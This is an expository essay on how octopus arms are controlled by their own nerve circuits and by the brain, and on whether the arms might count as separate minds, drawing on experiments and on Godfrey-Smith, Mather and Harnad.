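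The suckers are extremely sensitive. A sucker 3 millimetres across has tens of thousands of receptors, compared with a few hundred touch receptors in a similar area of a human fingertip. Most of the sucker's receptors detect chemicals, so an octopus in effect tastes what it touches.

Olson and colleagues found that the cell bodies in the cord form a row of segments, and that nerves leave through the gaps between them. Nerves from neighbouring gaps follow different paths, which suggests that several segments have to work together to move the muscle around them. In Popular Science's *Why every arm of an octopus moves with a mind of its own*, Olson describes the segments as "repeated processing units" that divide the control of the arm into smaller jobs. This interpretation is reasonable, but the anatomy can't show what the segments do while an octopus is moving.

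Segments alone wouldn't explain how distant parts of an arm work together. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, used dyes and antibodies to trace the fibres that run lengthwise through the arms of the California two-spot octopus. They found several tracts inside the cord that connect each sucker's swelling to the next. They also found that the large bundles leading to the brain divide into four smaller tracts. One connects mainly with the suckers, and the others seem to connect mainly with the arm muscles. Some fibres in these bundles appear to run from one part of the arm to another, so the main route to the brain may also carry many signals between parts of the arm.

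At the base of the arms, a ring of nerve tissue called the *interbrachial commissure* joins the nerve cords of the eight arms. Signals can therefore pass from arm to arm without going through the brain. In 2022 Adam Kuuspalu, Melina Hale and a colleague described other nerve cords that connect non-neighbouring arms. If these cords carry sensory and motor signals, they would let those arms communicate rapidly, according to Scientific American.

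### What an arm can do without the brain

Some octopuses shed an arm to distract a predator, and the arm keeps moving long afterwards, according to OIST. Biologists study severed arms to learn what the arm's nervous system can do without the brain.

Rowell (1963), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Pathways in the Arm of Octopus*, stimulated isolated arms with fine electrodes and cut different parts of their nervous system. The isolated arms still had reflexes, which disappeared when Rowell cut the nerves running from the nerve cord to the muscles and skin. The circuits for the reflexes of a single sucker were confined to the swellings of the cord. Stimulating the cord could move many suckers, together or one after another. Rowell inferred that some signals travel directly along the arm while others pass through a chain of neurons.

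Suckers also *recruit* one another. When one touches something, the neighbouring suckers and muscle bend towards it. If those suckers make contact too, they recruit their own neighbours, and the arm may wrap around a piece of food or mould itself to a rock. Severed arms still do this. Sivitilli and colleagues suggest that an octopus uses this simple reflex to search crevices, grip objects and hold prey, without the brain having to plan the shape of the arm. If two objects attract the same suckers at once, the researchers presume that the suckers respond to the stronger stimulus, but nobody has identified the mechanism.

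Reaching involves the whole arm. An octopus usually reaches for a target by sending a bend along its arm towards the tip, pushed forward by a wave of stiffening muscle. In *Organization of octopus arm movements*, Gutfreund, Flash and colleagues (1996) found that the bend's speed followed the same pattern in different reaches, after adjusting for the distance and speed of each movement. When an octopus extended two arms together, their speeds followed identical patterns. A stored motor programme would explain this regularity, as it does in human movement.

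Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) showed in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* that the motor programme for extending an arm is in the arm itself. They cut the connection between the arms and the brain, then stimulated the arms by touch or with electricity. The arms extended almost exactly as they do in normal animals. A short train of electrical pulses to the fibre bundles was enough to set off the whole movement. This is the best single piece of evidence for delegation in an octopus, because the arm supplied the details of a movement that octopuses make voluntarily. But the experimenters supplied the signal to start, and the arm had no goal to reach, so the experiment does not show what normally determines when the arm extends and towards what.

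Octopuses use a different movement, called *fetching*, to bring food to their mouths. The arm temporarily stiffens into three sections, with bends that act like joints. The two sections nearest the body are about the same length, and the third holds the food. The arm then folds at a temporary elbow. Levy and Hochner (2017) explain in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* that this elbow forms where two waves of muscle activity collide. One wave starts where the suckers hold the food and travels towards the body, and the other starts at the base of the arm and travels outwards.

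If the waves start at the same time and move at the same speed, they meet halfway. For example, if a sucker 20 centimetres from the base is holding a shrimp, the elbow forms at 10 centimetres. The arm's own activity thus locates the midpoint, so the brain doesn't have to calculate it.

Levy and Hochner conclude that the fetching programme, like the reaching programme, is in the arm, but the evidence seems weaker for fetching. Sivitilli and colleagues list several movements that researchers can produce in severed arms, including reaching, gripping, probing, recoiling and sucker recruitment, but not fetching. The wave from the base could depend on a signal from the brain. Fetching also varies. Kennedy, Buresch and colleagues (2020), in *Octopus arms exhibit exceptional flexibility*, saw octopuses pull food straight in when they had little room to move the arm.

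Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025), in *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, removed arms from seven anaesthetised octopuses, inserted 16 carbon-fibre electrodes into each exposed cord, and touched the arm or gave it an electric shock. The number of nerve impulses in the first tenth of a second helped predict the arm's response. Their computer models predicted with about 89% accuracy whether the arm would move, and with about 75% accuracy whether it would swing sideways or curl as if to grasp something. Despite the words "in vivo" in the title, the recordings came from detached arms, so they show that activity in the cord contains information about the coming movement even when the brain has no part in it.

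### What the brain sends to the arms

In mammals, the brain areas that control movement contain a rough somatotopic map, so stimulating one place tends to move the hand and stimulating another the foot. Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues (2009), in *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, looked for a similar map in the octopus. They stimulated the basal lobes, the highest motor centres, in animals that were free to move.

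They found no place where stimulation moved only one arm or any other single body part. Several arms moved together, and stimulating different places could produce the same movement. Stronger currents added components to the movement until a complex action appeared. Carls-Diamante infers that the basal lobes represent motor programmes instead of body parts, and that they send commands to several arms, perhaps all of them.

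The experiment gives good reason to think the octopus lacks the kind of map found in mammals, but it can't rule out every kind. An electrode excites many cells at once and could miss a map whose parts overlap or are scattered. *Cephalopod Brains* says only that there "may be none" and cites work that may suggest otherwise. Olson and Ragsdale also describe maps in the arms. The nerves from each sucker keep their spatial arrangement as they enter the arm's cord, forming a small map of that sucker.

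Even without a map, the brain might have separate fibres running to different places along an arm, so that a signal on one would start a movement near the tip and a signal on another would start it near the base. Zullo and colleagues tested this idea, known as "labelled lines", in their 2019 paper. They cut sections from the middle of octopus arms, exposed the nerve cord, and left a strip of muscle about a centimetre long attached to it. Then they stimulated the fibre bundle at different distances from the muscle, up to 3 centimetres on either side.

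If each fibre served only one place, the current needed to make the muscle contract should have depended on where it was applied, but it didn't. The fibres seemed to make contact with motor neurons all along their route. On this view, a command from the brain reaches much of the arm, and local circuits determine where the movement starts. But 3 centimetres is a small part of an arm that is typically about 25 centimetres long, and the microscope images weren't clear enough to show the contacts directly. Some fibres could still be more selective over longer distances.

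An octopus can move just one arm, which is hard to explain if commands are so general. One possible but unconfirmed explanation is that the brain normally inhibits all the arms, and sight or touch releases the one the octopus needs.

### Steering and learning

In 2011 Gutnick and three colleagues showed that a common octopus can guide an arm through a transparent maze to a target it sees. An arm has no eyes, so the visual information must have come from the brain. Because the brain directed a single arm without a map, the result also limits what we can conclude from the map's absence.

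In 2020 Gutnick's team ran a harder test in which the octopuses could see neither the food nor the arm. Six animals had to push an arm into an opaque Y-shaped tube and learn whether to go left or right. Both branches contained food, but a net blocked it in the wrong one. Five of the six learned the correct side. Another six had to learn whether the rough or the smooth branch was correct, whichever side it was on, and five succeeded. According to OIST, octopuses in the first experiment used quick, direct movements, while those in the second felt their way slowly and sometimes switched branches after touching the wall.

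Gutnick takes the left-right experiment as evidence that the brain has some sense of where the arm is or how it is moving. But the brain might instead have remembered which command it sent before the octopus got food and sent it again. That explanation wouldn't work for the texture experiment, because the rough branch could be on either side, so no fixed command would reach it reliably. The texture experiment is therefore better evidence that what the arm feels can affect a choice that depends on the brain.

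In both experiments, octopuses that had learned the task could do it with arms they hadn't used before, so it is unlikely that each arm had learned separately. Older work on brain damage also makes it less plausible that the ring between the arms passed on what one arm had learned, though this is possible in principle. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes blinded octopuses that learned to tell two textures apart with one arm. They got sardine for taking one object and a mild electric shock for taking the other. Octopuses without the upper part of the brain never learned to refuse the object that brought a shock. The surgery may have affected how they responded to shock as well as what they could learn, but either way the intact arms couldn't learn the task by themselves.

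The brain seems to have little detailed information about an arm's position. Rowell (1966), in *Activity of Interneurones in the Arm of Octopus In Response to Tactile Stimulation*, found cells in the swellings of the cord that responded to proprioceptive signals from their own sucker. Sivitilli and colleagues report that nobody has found such detailed signals in the fibre bundles that lead to the brain. The biologist Martin Wells found that octopuses couldn't learn to tell objects apart by weight or by the direction of a texture. A person can tell which of two jars is heavier by how hard their muscles work to lift each one. An octopus arm must also adjust to the weight, but the brain apparently can't use those adjustments to learn which jar contains food.

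Wells's results are compatible with Gutnick's, because an octopus might know that its arm went left and touched something rough without knowing the angle of each sucker. Octopuses also get quicker at opening jars with practice, which suggests that their brains retain something about how to handle an object.

The brain can also override what an arm would do on its own. A chemical in octopus skin normally stops suckers from gripping it, which helps keep the arms from sticking to each other. Severed arms still avoid gripping skin, so the reflex doesn't need the brain, but in a whole animal the brain seems able to suppress it. This suggests that the arm has a default response that the brain can permit or prevent.

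It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a reflex is local to the arm. An octopus's arm tips pull away from light even when the animal can't see them. Sivitilli and colleagues report that this response probably involves the brain, though it looks like another reflex in the arm.

### Crawling and searching with several arms

Most animals walk with a regular rhythm produced by groups of neurons called *central pattern generators*. In 2015 Guy Levy, Tamar Flash and Binyamin Hochner reported that octopuses crawl without a regular rhythm. An octopus attaches some of an arm's suckers to the ground and lengthens the part of the arm nearest its body, which pushes the body away. Each arm pushes in one fixed direction, determined by its position around the body, and all the active arms push about equally hard. If two neighbouring arms push together, the octopus moves along a line midway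 between their directions. It can change course without turning its body by using different arms.

Levy and Hochner compared records of crawling octopuses and walking insects. The insects moved with an obvious rhythm, but the octopuses' arms pushed in no apparent order. They conclude that the octopus chooses which arms to use from moment to moment. If so, controlling direction is simple enough for the brain to handle, since it has to select the arms but not shape their movements.

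But the lack of a rhythm doesn't show where the selection happens. Sivitilli and colleagues think the brain may do it, but they also cite evidence that arms can coordinate after losing their connection to the brain. Cutting an arm's connection to the ring affects how well that arm works with the others during crawling. Shen (2013), in *Octopuses Propelled by Wormlike Movement*, also reports that a scientist named Dyhr thinks the animal's responses to its surroundings may be hiding a weak rhythm. The example of crawling that Levy and Hochner analyse lasts only about six seconds, so a slow rhythm would be hard to detect.

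In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) studied how octopuses search a space they can't see into. The researchers built an opaque dome with curved openings, covered it with small rocks, and put one of five items inside, such as a live crab, a plastic crab or a disc flavoured with crab. They filmed the arms through a glass wall on one side. Fourteen octopuses took part in 117 trials.

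In 88 of the trials, an octopus put in one of its four front arms first, perhaps because it was still using its eyes to aim. On later approaches it was about equally likely to start with a front or a back arm. It most often had three, four or five arms inside at once, while the rest held on to the outside. After one arm touched the item, the next to join in was an immediate neighbour 44% of the time, compared with about 29% if octopuses chose at random from the other seven arms.

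We would expect this preference for neighbours if signals travel around the ring. Other researchers have found that touching one arm makes the nearest arm turn towards the spot, even when the arms are disconnected from the brain. But more than half of the arms that joined in were further away, often because they were near an opening. The brain might have chosen these arms, signals might have passed between distant arms, or the arms might already have been exploring. Gendreau and colleagues suspect that the brain and arms communicate during this kind of searching, but their experiment wasn't designed to separate the brain's role from that of the arms.

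### Do the arms ever pull against each other?

In a university newspaper, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith describes how an octopus may behave in an unfamiliar tank, with some arms huddling in a corner while others head for food. The story is popular because it seems to show the arms in conflict. It doesn't include how many animals were tested, how often this happened or how hard each arm pulled, so it deserves much less weight than the experiments with severed arms or mazes.

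There is good evidence that an octopus's arms can do different tasks at the same time. In Gendreau and colleagues' experiment, some arms handled the item while others continued to explore and others held on to the dome. An arm gripping the dome and another stretching away from it were probably helping each other, even if they seemed to have different goals, because an octopus that let go of the dome would find it harder to search inside.

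The story could still be true, because local reflexes could easily make one arm hold on to a surface while the brain tries to move the animal away from it. Researchers could test this well by putting many octopuses in new tanks, with and without food, and measuring the forces on each arm. If the arms did pull in opposite directions, researchers could find out whether the conflict depended on the brain.

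### One reach, step by step

When an octopus sees a crab and reaches for it with one arm, the brain must begin the reach, because only the brain receives information from the eyes. The brain also chooses to go after the crab. We know it can direct a single arm, but not how it selects one when its commands seem to spread widely.

The brain then has to aim the arm. Levy and Hochner calculate that it needs to control only three or four quantities during a reach. Two set the direction of the base of the arm, one controls the wave that drives the bend forward, and a fourth may control how much the arm lengthens. The evidence for central control is strongest for direction, since octopuses can aim an arm by sight.

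Next, the bend travels towards the tip. Sumbre's experiment showed that the circuits in the arm can produce this movement without the brain. The brain probably scales the movement to suit the distance, but it isn't clear how much it intervenes once the arm is moving. Signals travel along the cord at about 2.5 to 3 metres per second, so they take roughly a tenth of a second to cover a 25-centimetre arm. That leaves time for the brain to correct a slow reach, though not necessarily a fast one. If the arm has to pass through a narrow gap, the bend can start halfway along the arm. Sivitilli and colleagues think that sensory signals within the arm cause this adjustment, but the brain may contribute.

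When a sucker touches a crab, it grips the crab and neighbouring suckers join in. Severed arms do this too, so the control is local. The brain receives some information about the contact, including enough about texture to guide a choice in a maze, but it may receive little about the position of individual suckers. Nearby arms may also turn towards the crab, and the nerve ring connecting the arms could coordinate this without the brain.

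Finally, the octopus brings the crab to its mouth. The elbow's position is set by where two waves meet within the arm, but researchers haven't established whether the brain has to start the wave at the base. The brain also influences whether the octopus keeps what it has caught, since an animal without the upper part of its brain can't learn to refuse an object that gives it a shock.

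## Are octopus arms like human movements left to run themselves?

An octopus's brain can start a reach and leave the arm's own circuits to carry it out, much as a person decides to walk and leaves most of the stepping to the brainstem and spinal cord. Nobody thinks the walker's spinal cord is a second person. This suggests an argument that the octopus's arms aren't extra minds either:

1. People delegate much of their movement to processes that are not separate minds.
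2. An octopus's arms are delegated processes of the same kind.
3. So an octopus's arms are not separate minds.

The problem is that "of the same kind" is ambiguous. It could mean only that a centre sets a goal and something else works out the details. The evidence for premise 2 is then good, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it is possible to delegate to a mind, as a restaurant owner does when leaving the menu to the chef. It could instead mean that the arms also lack whatever a process needs to be a mind. The conclusion then follows, but anyone who doubted it will doubt premise 2 for the same reason. To get further, we need to know why the human processes aren't minds and whether the same reason applies to arms.

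In *What and where is an octopus's mind?*, the psychologist Jennifer Mather (2019) defines a mind as whatever controls an organism's behaviour by seeking information, organising it and using it flexibly. The human processes do badly by this standard. An isolated spinal cord pulls a foot away from a pin but doesn't seek information. The fast process that redirects a pointing hand follows a dot when it jumps but apparently can't use the dot's colour. So premise 1 is reasonable for ordinary movement, though anarchic hand may be an exception when the damage includes the corpus callosum.

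Arms are a harder case, because they explore. Mather (2019), in *What is in an octopus's mind?*, counts exploration by the arms as a sign of a controlling mind that is motivated to gather information. But severed arms also probe their surroundings, so if probing is enough for a mind, a severed arm has one. It seems more plausible that probing is a sign of a mind only when the animal uses what it finds. Octopuses in an opaque maze did this when they chose a branch by its texture. Meunier (2026), in *Poulpe*, concludes from that experiment that an exploring arm also informs the brain.

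### Evidence that the brain delegates to the arms

Pellis (2019), in *The ‘Thing’ from this world*, describes a simple division of labour in which the brain sets a goal, such as reaching for a crab, and circuits in the arm determine the movements needed to achieve it. The best evidence is that a brief electrical stimulus makes an arm disconnected from the brain extend almost normally. Sivitilli and colleagues compare the arrangement to *hybrid control* in engineering, in which a higher level chooses among a few distinct modes and a lower level makes the continuous adjustments that each mode requires. For example, the octopus's brain might choose between searching and gripping, and the arm would adjust its shape accordingly.

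Local control spares the brain a great deal of work. Engineers describe a robot arm's pose with one number per joint, but an octopus arm can bend anywhere, so Sivitilli and colleagues sort its possible movements by what controls them. The brain has to handle only a few settings for the whole arm, such as where it bends and which sections lengthen. Local circuits control the many more settings for single suckers and the muscle around them. The arm also changes shape passively, when soft flesh moulds to a rock without a command from any neuron.

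A human hand gets similar help when the fingertips flatten against a mug. Engineers have built robot hands that have several joints but only one motor and close around whatever they touch. *Octopus arm movements under constrained conditions* makes the related point that the octopus has far fewer variables to control because reaching and fetching are so stereotyped.

The brain can also make an arm do something it would be unlikely to do alone. Sivitilli and colleagues explain that a robot that reacts only to its immediate surroundings tends to be "greedy", taking whichever step looks best at the moment. If it always took the road that pointed most directly at its destination, it could get stuck in a dead end. In the transparent maze, an arm had to leave the water to reach the food, and Godfrey-Smith explains that its chemical sensors could not guide it there. An arm that followed the taste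 of food would probably have stayed in the water, but nearly all the octopuses learned to send an arm through the air.

People have similar control over their legs when they stop at a kerb. This control is better evidence of delegation than the arm's ability to move by itself, because it shows that the goal can come from the brain. The octopus brain's apparent ability to suppress the reflex that stops suckers from gripping skin is also evidence of delegation.

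Vertebrate bodies also contain more local control than people usually notice. Pellis gives the example of the gut, whose nervous system does much to regulate digestion by itself. His claim that it has nearly as many neurons as the central nervous system can't be right for humans, since the gut is usually estimated to have a few hundred million neurons and the brain about 86 billion. Still, few people think the gut has a mind, though it has about as many neurons as an octopus has in its arms.

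Mather concludes that octopuses and vertebrates may differ only in degree. She cites embryological work suggesting that the arms' nerve cords are similar to the human spinal cord, a comparison that Olson and Ragsdale also make. Her best example is octopuses that carry halves of coconut shells across open sand and later shelter in them. The arms' circuits must organise the grip, but Mather doesn't think they help decide to bring the shells.

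### An arm with an elbow

Octopus movement most resembles human movement in fetching, when an arm brings food to the mouth as if it had joints. This surprised the scientists who discovered it, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Like Human, Like Octopus*.

In *Octopuses Use a Human-like Strategy to Control Precise Point-to-Point Arm Movements*, Sumbre, Fiorito and colleagues (2006) then investigated how the arm places its joints. They found that the elbow forms where two waves of muscle activity collide, which keeps the sections on either side of it about equal in length.

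Equal sections make the task easier. Suppose each has length *a*, the section nearest the body points at an angle *α*, and the elbow bends by an angle *β*. If we ignore the short section that holds the food, the food's position relative to the base of the arm is

*x* = *a* cos *α* + *a* cos(*α* + *β*)

*y* = *a* sin *α* + *a* sin(*α* + *β*)

If the elbow folds completely, *β* is 180 degrees and both sums are zero, whatever the values of *a* and *α*. The food then arrives at the base of the arm, close to the mouth. A real arm doesn't fold quite flat, but the example shows why an octopus doesn't need to calculate a new path for every piece of food.

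Sumbre and colleagues also looked for what stays the same from one fetch to the next. If the nervous system plans the food's path through the water and lets the joints turn as needed, the path should be more regular than the joint rotations. The reverse should hold if it plans the rotations and the path follows from them. They found that the joint rotations were more regular, as other researchers had found in some human arm movements. *How The Octopus Forms An Elbow* (2006) emphasises how far apart octopuses and humans are in evolution and anatomy. Sumbre and colleagues suggest that both arrived at a jointed limb, controlled through its joints, because it is the best solution for precise point-to-point movements.

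The result supports the comparison with delegated movement less than the word "human-like" suggests. Bones fix the position of a person's elbow, whereas an octopus's arm has to form one each time it eats, so the likeness is more in the shape of the movement than in what controls it. And if this way of moving is the best solution, we would expect any well-adapted system to use it, whether or not the part controlling the limb had a mind. The study is some evidence about how the octopus organises control, but almost none about how many minds the animal has or what it feels.

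### Where the comparison is weaker

A person can usually take back some control of the movements they have delegated. Someone walking without thinking about it can still decide to lift one big toe. The brain's somatotopic maps presumably help with this, as does a more direct route from the cortex to the motor neurons, which Sivitilli and colleagues contrast with the octopus's arrangement. The octopus's higher motor centres seem to have no somatotopic map, so its brain may be unable to take over the details of a movement.

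That is a difference in how control is organised, but it has led to claims about minds. Carls-Diamante describes a proposal by Frank Grasso that the octopus has "two brains", one of which is the network connecting the arms. Grasso imagines an "octo-munculus", a map of the body spread across the arms and a centre in the brain. But we can't tell from the map's location whether there is a second mind to use it. A missing map might matter more to what the octopus feels. If its brain can't tell where a touch came from, the touch might feel as if it had no particular location.

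It is also uncertain how much the brain knows about where the arms are. *Classification and Evaluation of Octopus‐Inspired Suction Cups for Soft Continuum Robots* describes experiments in which Martin Wells's octopuses treated objects as identical if they had the same ratio of flat surface to corner. Apparently they judged an object by what the suckers felt and couldn't use the way the arm bent around it. Godfrey-Smith says it is hard to know whether octopuses lack proprioception altogether or have some hidden form of it. He also says that several people have compared them with Ian Waterman. The comparison is imperfect, because Waterman has to concentrate to move, whereas an octopus's arms can do much without supervision.

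A recent experiment suggests that octopuses have some sense of their own bodies. In the "rubber hand" illusion, a person watches someone stroke a fake hand while feeling strokes on their own hidden hand, and starts to feel that the fake one is theirs. Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* reports a similar effect in octopuses. Researchers hid the octopus's real arm behind a partition and stroked it at the same time as a model arm made of soft gel. When they then pinched the model, the octopuses reacted defensively. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Octopuses fall for the rubber hand illusion just like humans* (2025), Godfrey-Smith says the result suggests "quite a rich body image".

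The octopus's brain evidently combines visual information with sensation from the arm. This doesn't require precise proprioception, and poor proprioception might even make it easier for the octopus to mistake a fake arm for a real one. The information the brain has about the arms affects what the octopus can feel, so the octopus might taste a crab without feeling where its arm is. That doesn't give us a reason to think that something else in the octopus feels the arm's position instead.

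The arms' rich sensing and possible memory are more relevant to how many minds an octopus has. Each arm collects far more detail than it can send to the brain. Godfrey-Smith reports that loops in the arm's circuits may also give it a simple short-term memory, though nobody knows what the octopus would use it for. Adamo (2019) points out in *Octopus* that the peripheral nervous system of molluscs, the group that includes octopuses, can learn even after scientists separate it from the central nervous system.

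Something that senses, remembers and learns is a better candidate for a mind than a stretch reflex is. But detailed sensing isn't enough. The human retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells and processes their signals before they reach the brain, yet it isn't a mind. There is also little evidence that octopus arms learn by themselves. According to Mather, a commentator who called the octopus a "community of independent minds" mistakenly believed that Wells had trained its arms independently of each other. Mather sees no evidence that the arms' circuits do anything more advanced than adjust movement to sensation.

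Another difference is that an octopus doesn't have to practise most of what its arms do. Its suckers recruit one another without training, whereas a pianist first has to think about each finger. In an essay quoted in The Dish's *Consider The Octopus* (2013), Godfrey-Smith says that when we watch our own arm move, we see the results of our choices, or of habits left by earlier choices. He imagines that an octopus would partly guide its arms and partly "just watch them go".

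This is a good objection to comparing octopus arms with piano playing, but people also do many things automatically without having learned them, such as pulling a foot away from a pin. Pellis describes infant rats whose hind legs still walked fairly well, and in step with the front legs, after damage to the lower spinal cord. In older rats, the same damage can prevent the cord from producing any walking, because neurons from the brain have gradually taken over its work. These rats begin with local control and become more dependent on the brain, the reverse of what happens when a person learns to drive.

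A nervous system organises built-in control differently from practised control. The difference may also affect how movement feels. A pianist can remember what it was like to attend to each finger, whereas an octopus may never have attended to its suckers one at a time. But the difference has little bearing on how many minds there are, because the spinal cord's reflexes are also built in and we don't count them as a second mind.

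Octopuses may delegate so much partly because their nerves are slow. Their nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrates. Adamo estimates that signals travel between the arms and the brain at about 4 metres per second, compared with 5 to 120 in insulated human fibres. In a giant Pacific octopus, which can measure 6 metres from arm tip to arm tip, a signal could take more than half a second to reach the brain from an arm tip.

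Adamo suggests that the arms may need considerable autonomy for this reason, but she doesn't conclude that they have minds. Octopuses might simply think more slowly. She also compares the arms with the human cerebellum, which sits somewhat apart from the rest of the brain. Scientists used to think the cerebellum dealt only with movement, but they now accept that it contributes to complex thought. The arms might likewise contribute to the octopus's thinking, although Adamo notes that slow fibres could limit this. If the arms do contribute, they still wouldn't be separate minds, but the reason would differ from the one in the delegation argument. They would be parts of the octopus's one mind, rather than tools that it uses.

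### Godfrey-Smith's attention conjecture

In 2010 Godfrey-Smith suggested that animal minds are less cohesive than human ones, and that consciousness might be the "unifying tool" that accounts for the difference, according to the Harvard Gazette. By 2019 he was giving attention a similar role in the octopus. He conjectures that an octopus acts as a unit when it is paying attention, such as when it jets away, displays with its whole body, reaches for something it has seen or works on its den. He has photographed an octopus attacking another with a single arm, which it holds like a cocked fist as it advances. Packard (2019) describes an octopus whose whole body responded as one when he switched off the lights above its tank. Godfrey-Smith thinks an octopus's arms may explore by themselves when it is neither paying attention nor resting.

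Godfrey-Smith also suggests that the arms may be too simple to have experiences of their own. There could instead be one subject of experience, which includes less of the body when the arms are partly directing themselves. If signals from the arms still reached the brain, wandering arms would produce sensations that the octopus couldn't predict, perhaps from several places at once. Its skin may also respond to changes in light. Godfrey-Smith says that trying to imagine all this puts him in "a rather hallucinogenic place".

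Attention could change how an octopus controls its arms without changing the size of the subject. People in Kloss and Kunde's experiment were worse at detecting a buzz on the hand when they hadn't noticed the change on the screen. We would normally say that they felt less, not that the subject had shrunk. An octopus might also be a subject of constant size that gets fainter sensations from some of its arms. To prefer Godfrey-Smith's description, we would need some sign that unattended arms drop out of the octopus's experience altogether.

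Attention and local control may also be less opposed than the conjecture suggests. In the transparent maze, the octopus was presumably paying close attention as it guided an arm by sight, yet the arm also felt its own way along. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* suggests that the arms' own nervous system may control the sweeping movements octopuses made inside the covered dome, but an octopus hunting for a hidden crab would be paying attention too. Godfrey-Smith can accommodate these cases because he allows that central and local control might mix as well as alternate, but the more they mix, the less an octopus's attention explains about what controls its arms.

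### The comparison with breathing

Breathing is closer to what Godfrey-Smith has in mind than driving or playing the piano is. Nobody has to learn it, it usually runs by itself, and a person can take control of it at any moment. Circuits in the brainstem produce the rhythm, which a swimmer can override until rising carbon dioxide forces a breath. People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare disorder that impairs automatic control, can still breathe deliberately but may stop when they fall asleep.

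In *Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replies to a correspondent who describes someone else driving a familiar route and not remembering it. Harnad says we can breathe deliberately and feel it, or breathe automatically without feeling it. In that sense he thinks people are "octopus-like", since they can do several things at once or switch between them.

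Breathing makes it easier to imagine a single subject that gains and loses control of part of its body. No second mind seems to take over when someone stops thinking about their breath. But the automatic circuits for breathing are in the brain, and the diaphragm stops if an injury cuts it off from them. An octopus arm can function much more independently, since it continues to move after amputation. It also searches for things and responds to what it finds, whereas automatic breathing repeats one movement and adjusts its rate and depth. Breathing is therefore a better model of how control could pass back and forth than of what an arm can do while the brain is busy.

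Harnad also warns against confusing the tissue that produces a feeling with whoever feels it. He imagines conjoined twins who share part of a brain and both feel a touch on an arm they share. He thinks each twin has their own feeling, even though some of the same tissue helps produce both. Similarly, neurons in an octopus's arm might help produce the taste of a crab without the arm tasting anything. The fact that about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms therefore doesn't show that the arms have feelings of their own.

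Godfrey-Smith's idea of a subject that varies in size could mean that an attentive octopus feels what is happening in more of its body, or that more of its nervous system helps to produce its feelings. One can happen without the other. People feel a stubbed toe in the toe, but the activity that produces the feeling is probably all in the brain.

Harnad's warning doesn't help us count the feelers, or subjects that feel, in an octopus. He accepts that one body could contain several, and we can only look for them by studying tissue and behaviour. An arm's nervous system could therefore be evidence for a second feeler, but we would need an argument connecting the two.

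### Why unnoticed doesn't mean unfelt

Suppose a woman walks to work and says when she arrives that she felt nothing of her legs. She may be right, or she may have felt them and forgotten, as Harnad allows. It may also be that some process involved in walking had a feeling that never reached the parts of her brain that remember and speak. Stopping her in the street to ask would give her less time to forget, but it wouldn't reveal a feeling she never had access to, because her answer would come from the same reporting system.

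The problem is easier to see as one of probability. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the delegated process feels nothing, let *F* be the hypothesis that it has a feeling the speaker can't access, and let *R* be the speaker's report of feeling nothing. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*U* | *R*) / P(*F* | *R*) = P(*R* | *U*) / P(*R* | *F*) × P(*U*) / P(*F*)

She would give the same report either way, so P(*R* | *U*) and P(*R* | *F*) are about equal, and the report barely changes the odds of *U* against *F*.

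This weakens one reason for accepting that people delegate movement to processes that aren't separate minds. It would seem obvious from our own experience that nobody else is moving our legs, even if that were false. We can still say that these processes are too limited to be minds by Mather's definition. But we can't use human reports to show that these processes feel nothing, and then conclude that an octopus's arm feels nothing when the brain ignores it.

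The best reply is that scientists can use reports indirectly, by finding out which kinds of brain activity accompany the feelings people report and then looking for that activity in places that can't report anything. Adamo cites evidence that human pain involves many brain areas becoming active together. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024), Godfrey-Smith associates felt experience with certain network interactions and large-scale patterns of activity in a nervous system. After a complete spinal injury, the cord below the injury has no connection to the brain networks involved in pain. This gives us a reason to doubt that it feels pain, apart from its inability to report any. Researchers could look for comparable large-scale patterns in octopus arms.

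This approach is reasonable, but it still relies partly on reports. If scientists identify a pattern by comparing what people report with what they don't, the pattern may be necessary for reporting a feeling but not for having it. Someone defending the reply could say that we have to start with the cases we know, and that if we reject this evidence we can't rule out feelings in the gut either. That defense seems good enough for the spinal cord, because so little suggests that it feels anything.

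The reply is less reassuring about an octopus arm, which has more than 40 million neurons, looping connections and much sensory information. The human comparison shows that an arm could move cleverly by itself without having a mind or feeling anything, since parts of the human body apparently do so. This is a good reason not to infer a mind from the movement alone, but it is much weaker evidence that the arm has no mind and feels nothing.

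### What would count against the attention conjecture

Researchers could test whether attention changes how octopuses use their arms. They might first train octopuses to choose between the rough and smooth branches of an opaque maze. On some trials, the octopuses would also have to watch a moving target to get a reward. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the arm in the maze should explore more independently while the octopus watches the target, and what the arm touches should have less influence on the animal's choice. If the arm moved the same way and the octopus chose just as well with or without a target to watch, that would count against the conjecture.

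The researchers would have to show that following the target used up the octopus's attention. One sign would be that octopuses followed the target less accurately when the two textures were harder to tell apart. Without such a check, they couldn't rule out that an octopus that did both tasks well just had attention to spare.

Distracted people miss things too, so bad choices by distracted octopuses wouldn't show that the subject had become smaller. It would be more revealing if an arm learned to avoid the rough branch while the octopus was watching the target, and kept avoiding it later, but the octopus couldn't make the same choice with any other arm. That would be a reason to doubt Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that the arms are too simple to have experiences of their own, though it wouldn't prove that they had any. In the existing maze experiments, octopuses could apply what they had learned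 when using untrained arms, but the researchers didn't distract them with a second task.

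## What split-brain patients show, and how their minds have been counted

An octopus arm that learned something the rest of the animal couldn't use would be much like one half of a split brain. Researchers have studied this kind of separation in people since the 1960s, and it is the main reason philosophers take seriously the idea that one body might contain two minds. They still disagree about how complete the separation is and whether it divides a person's experience or only the person's ability to use it.

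### The operation

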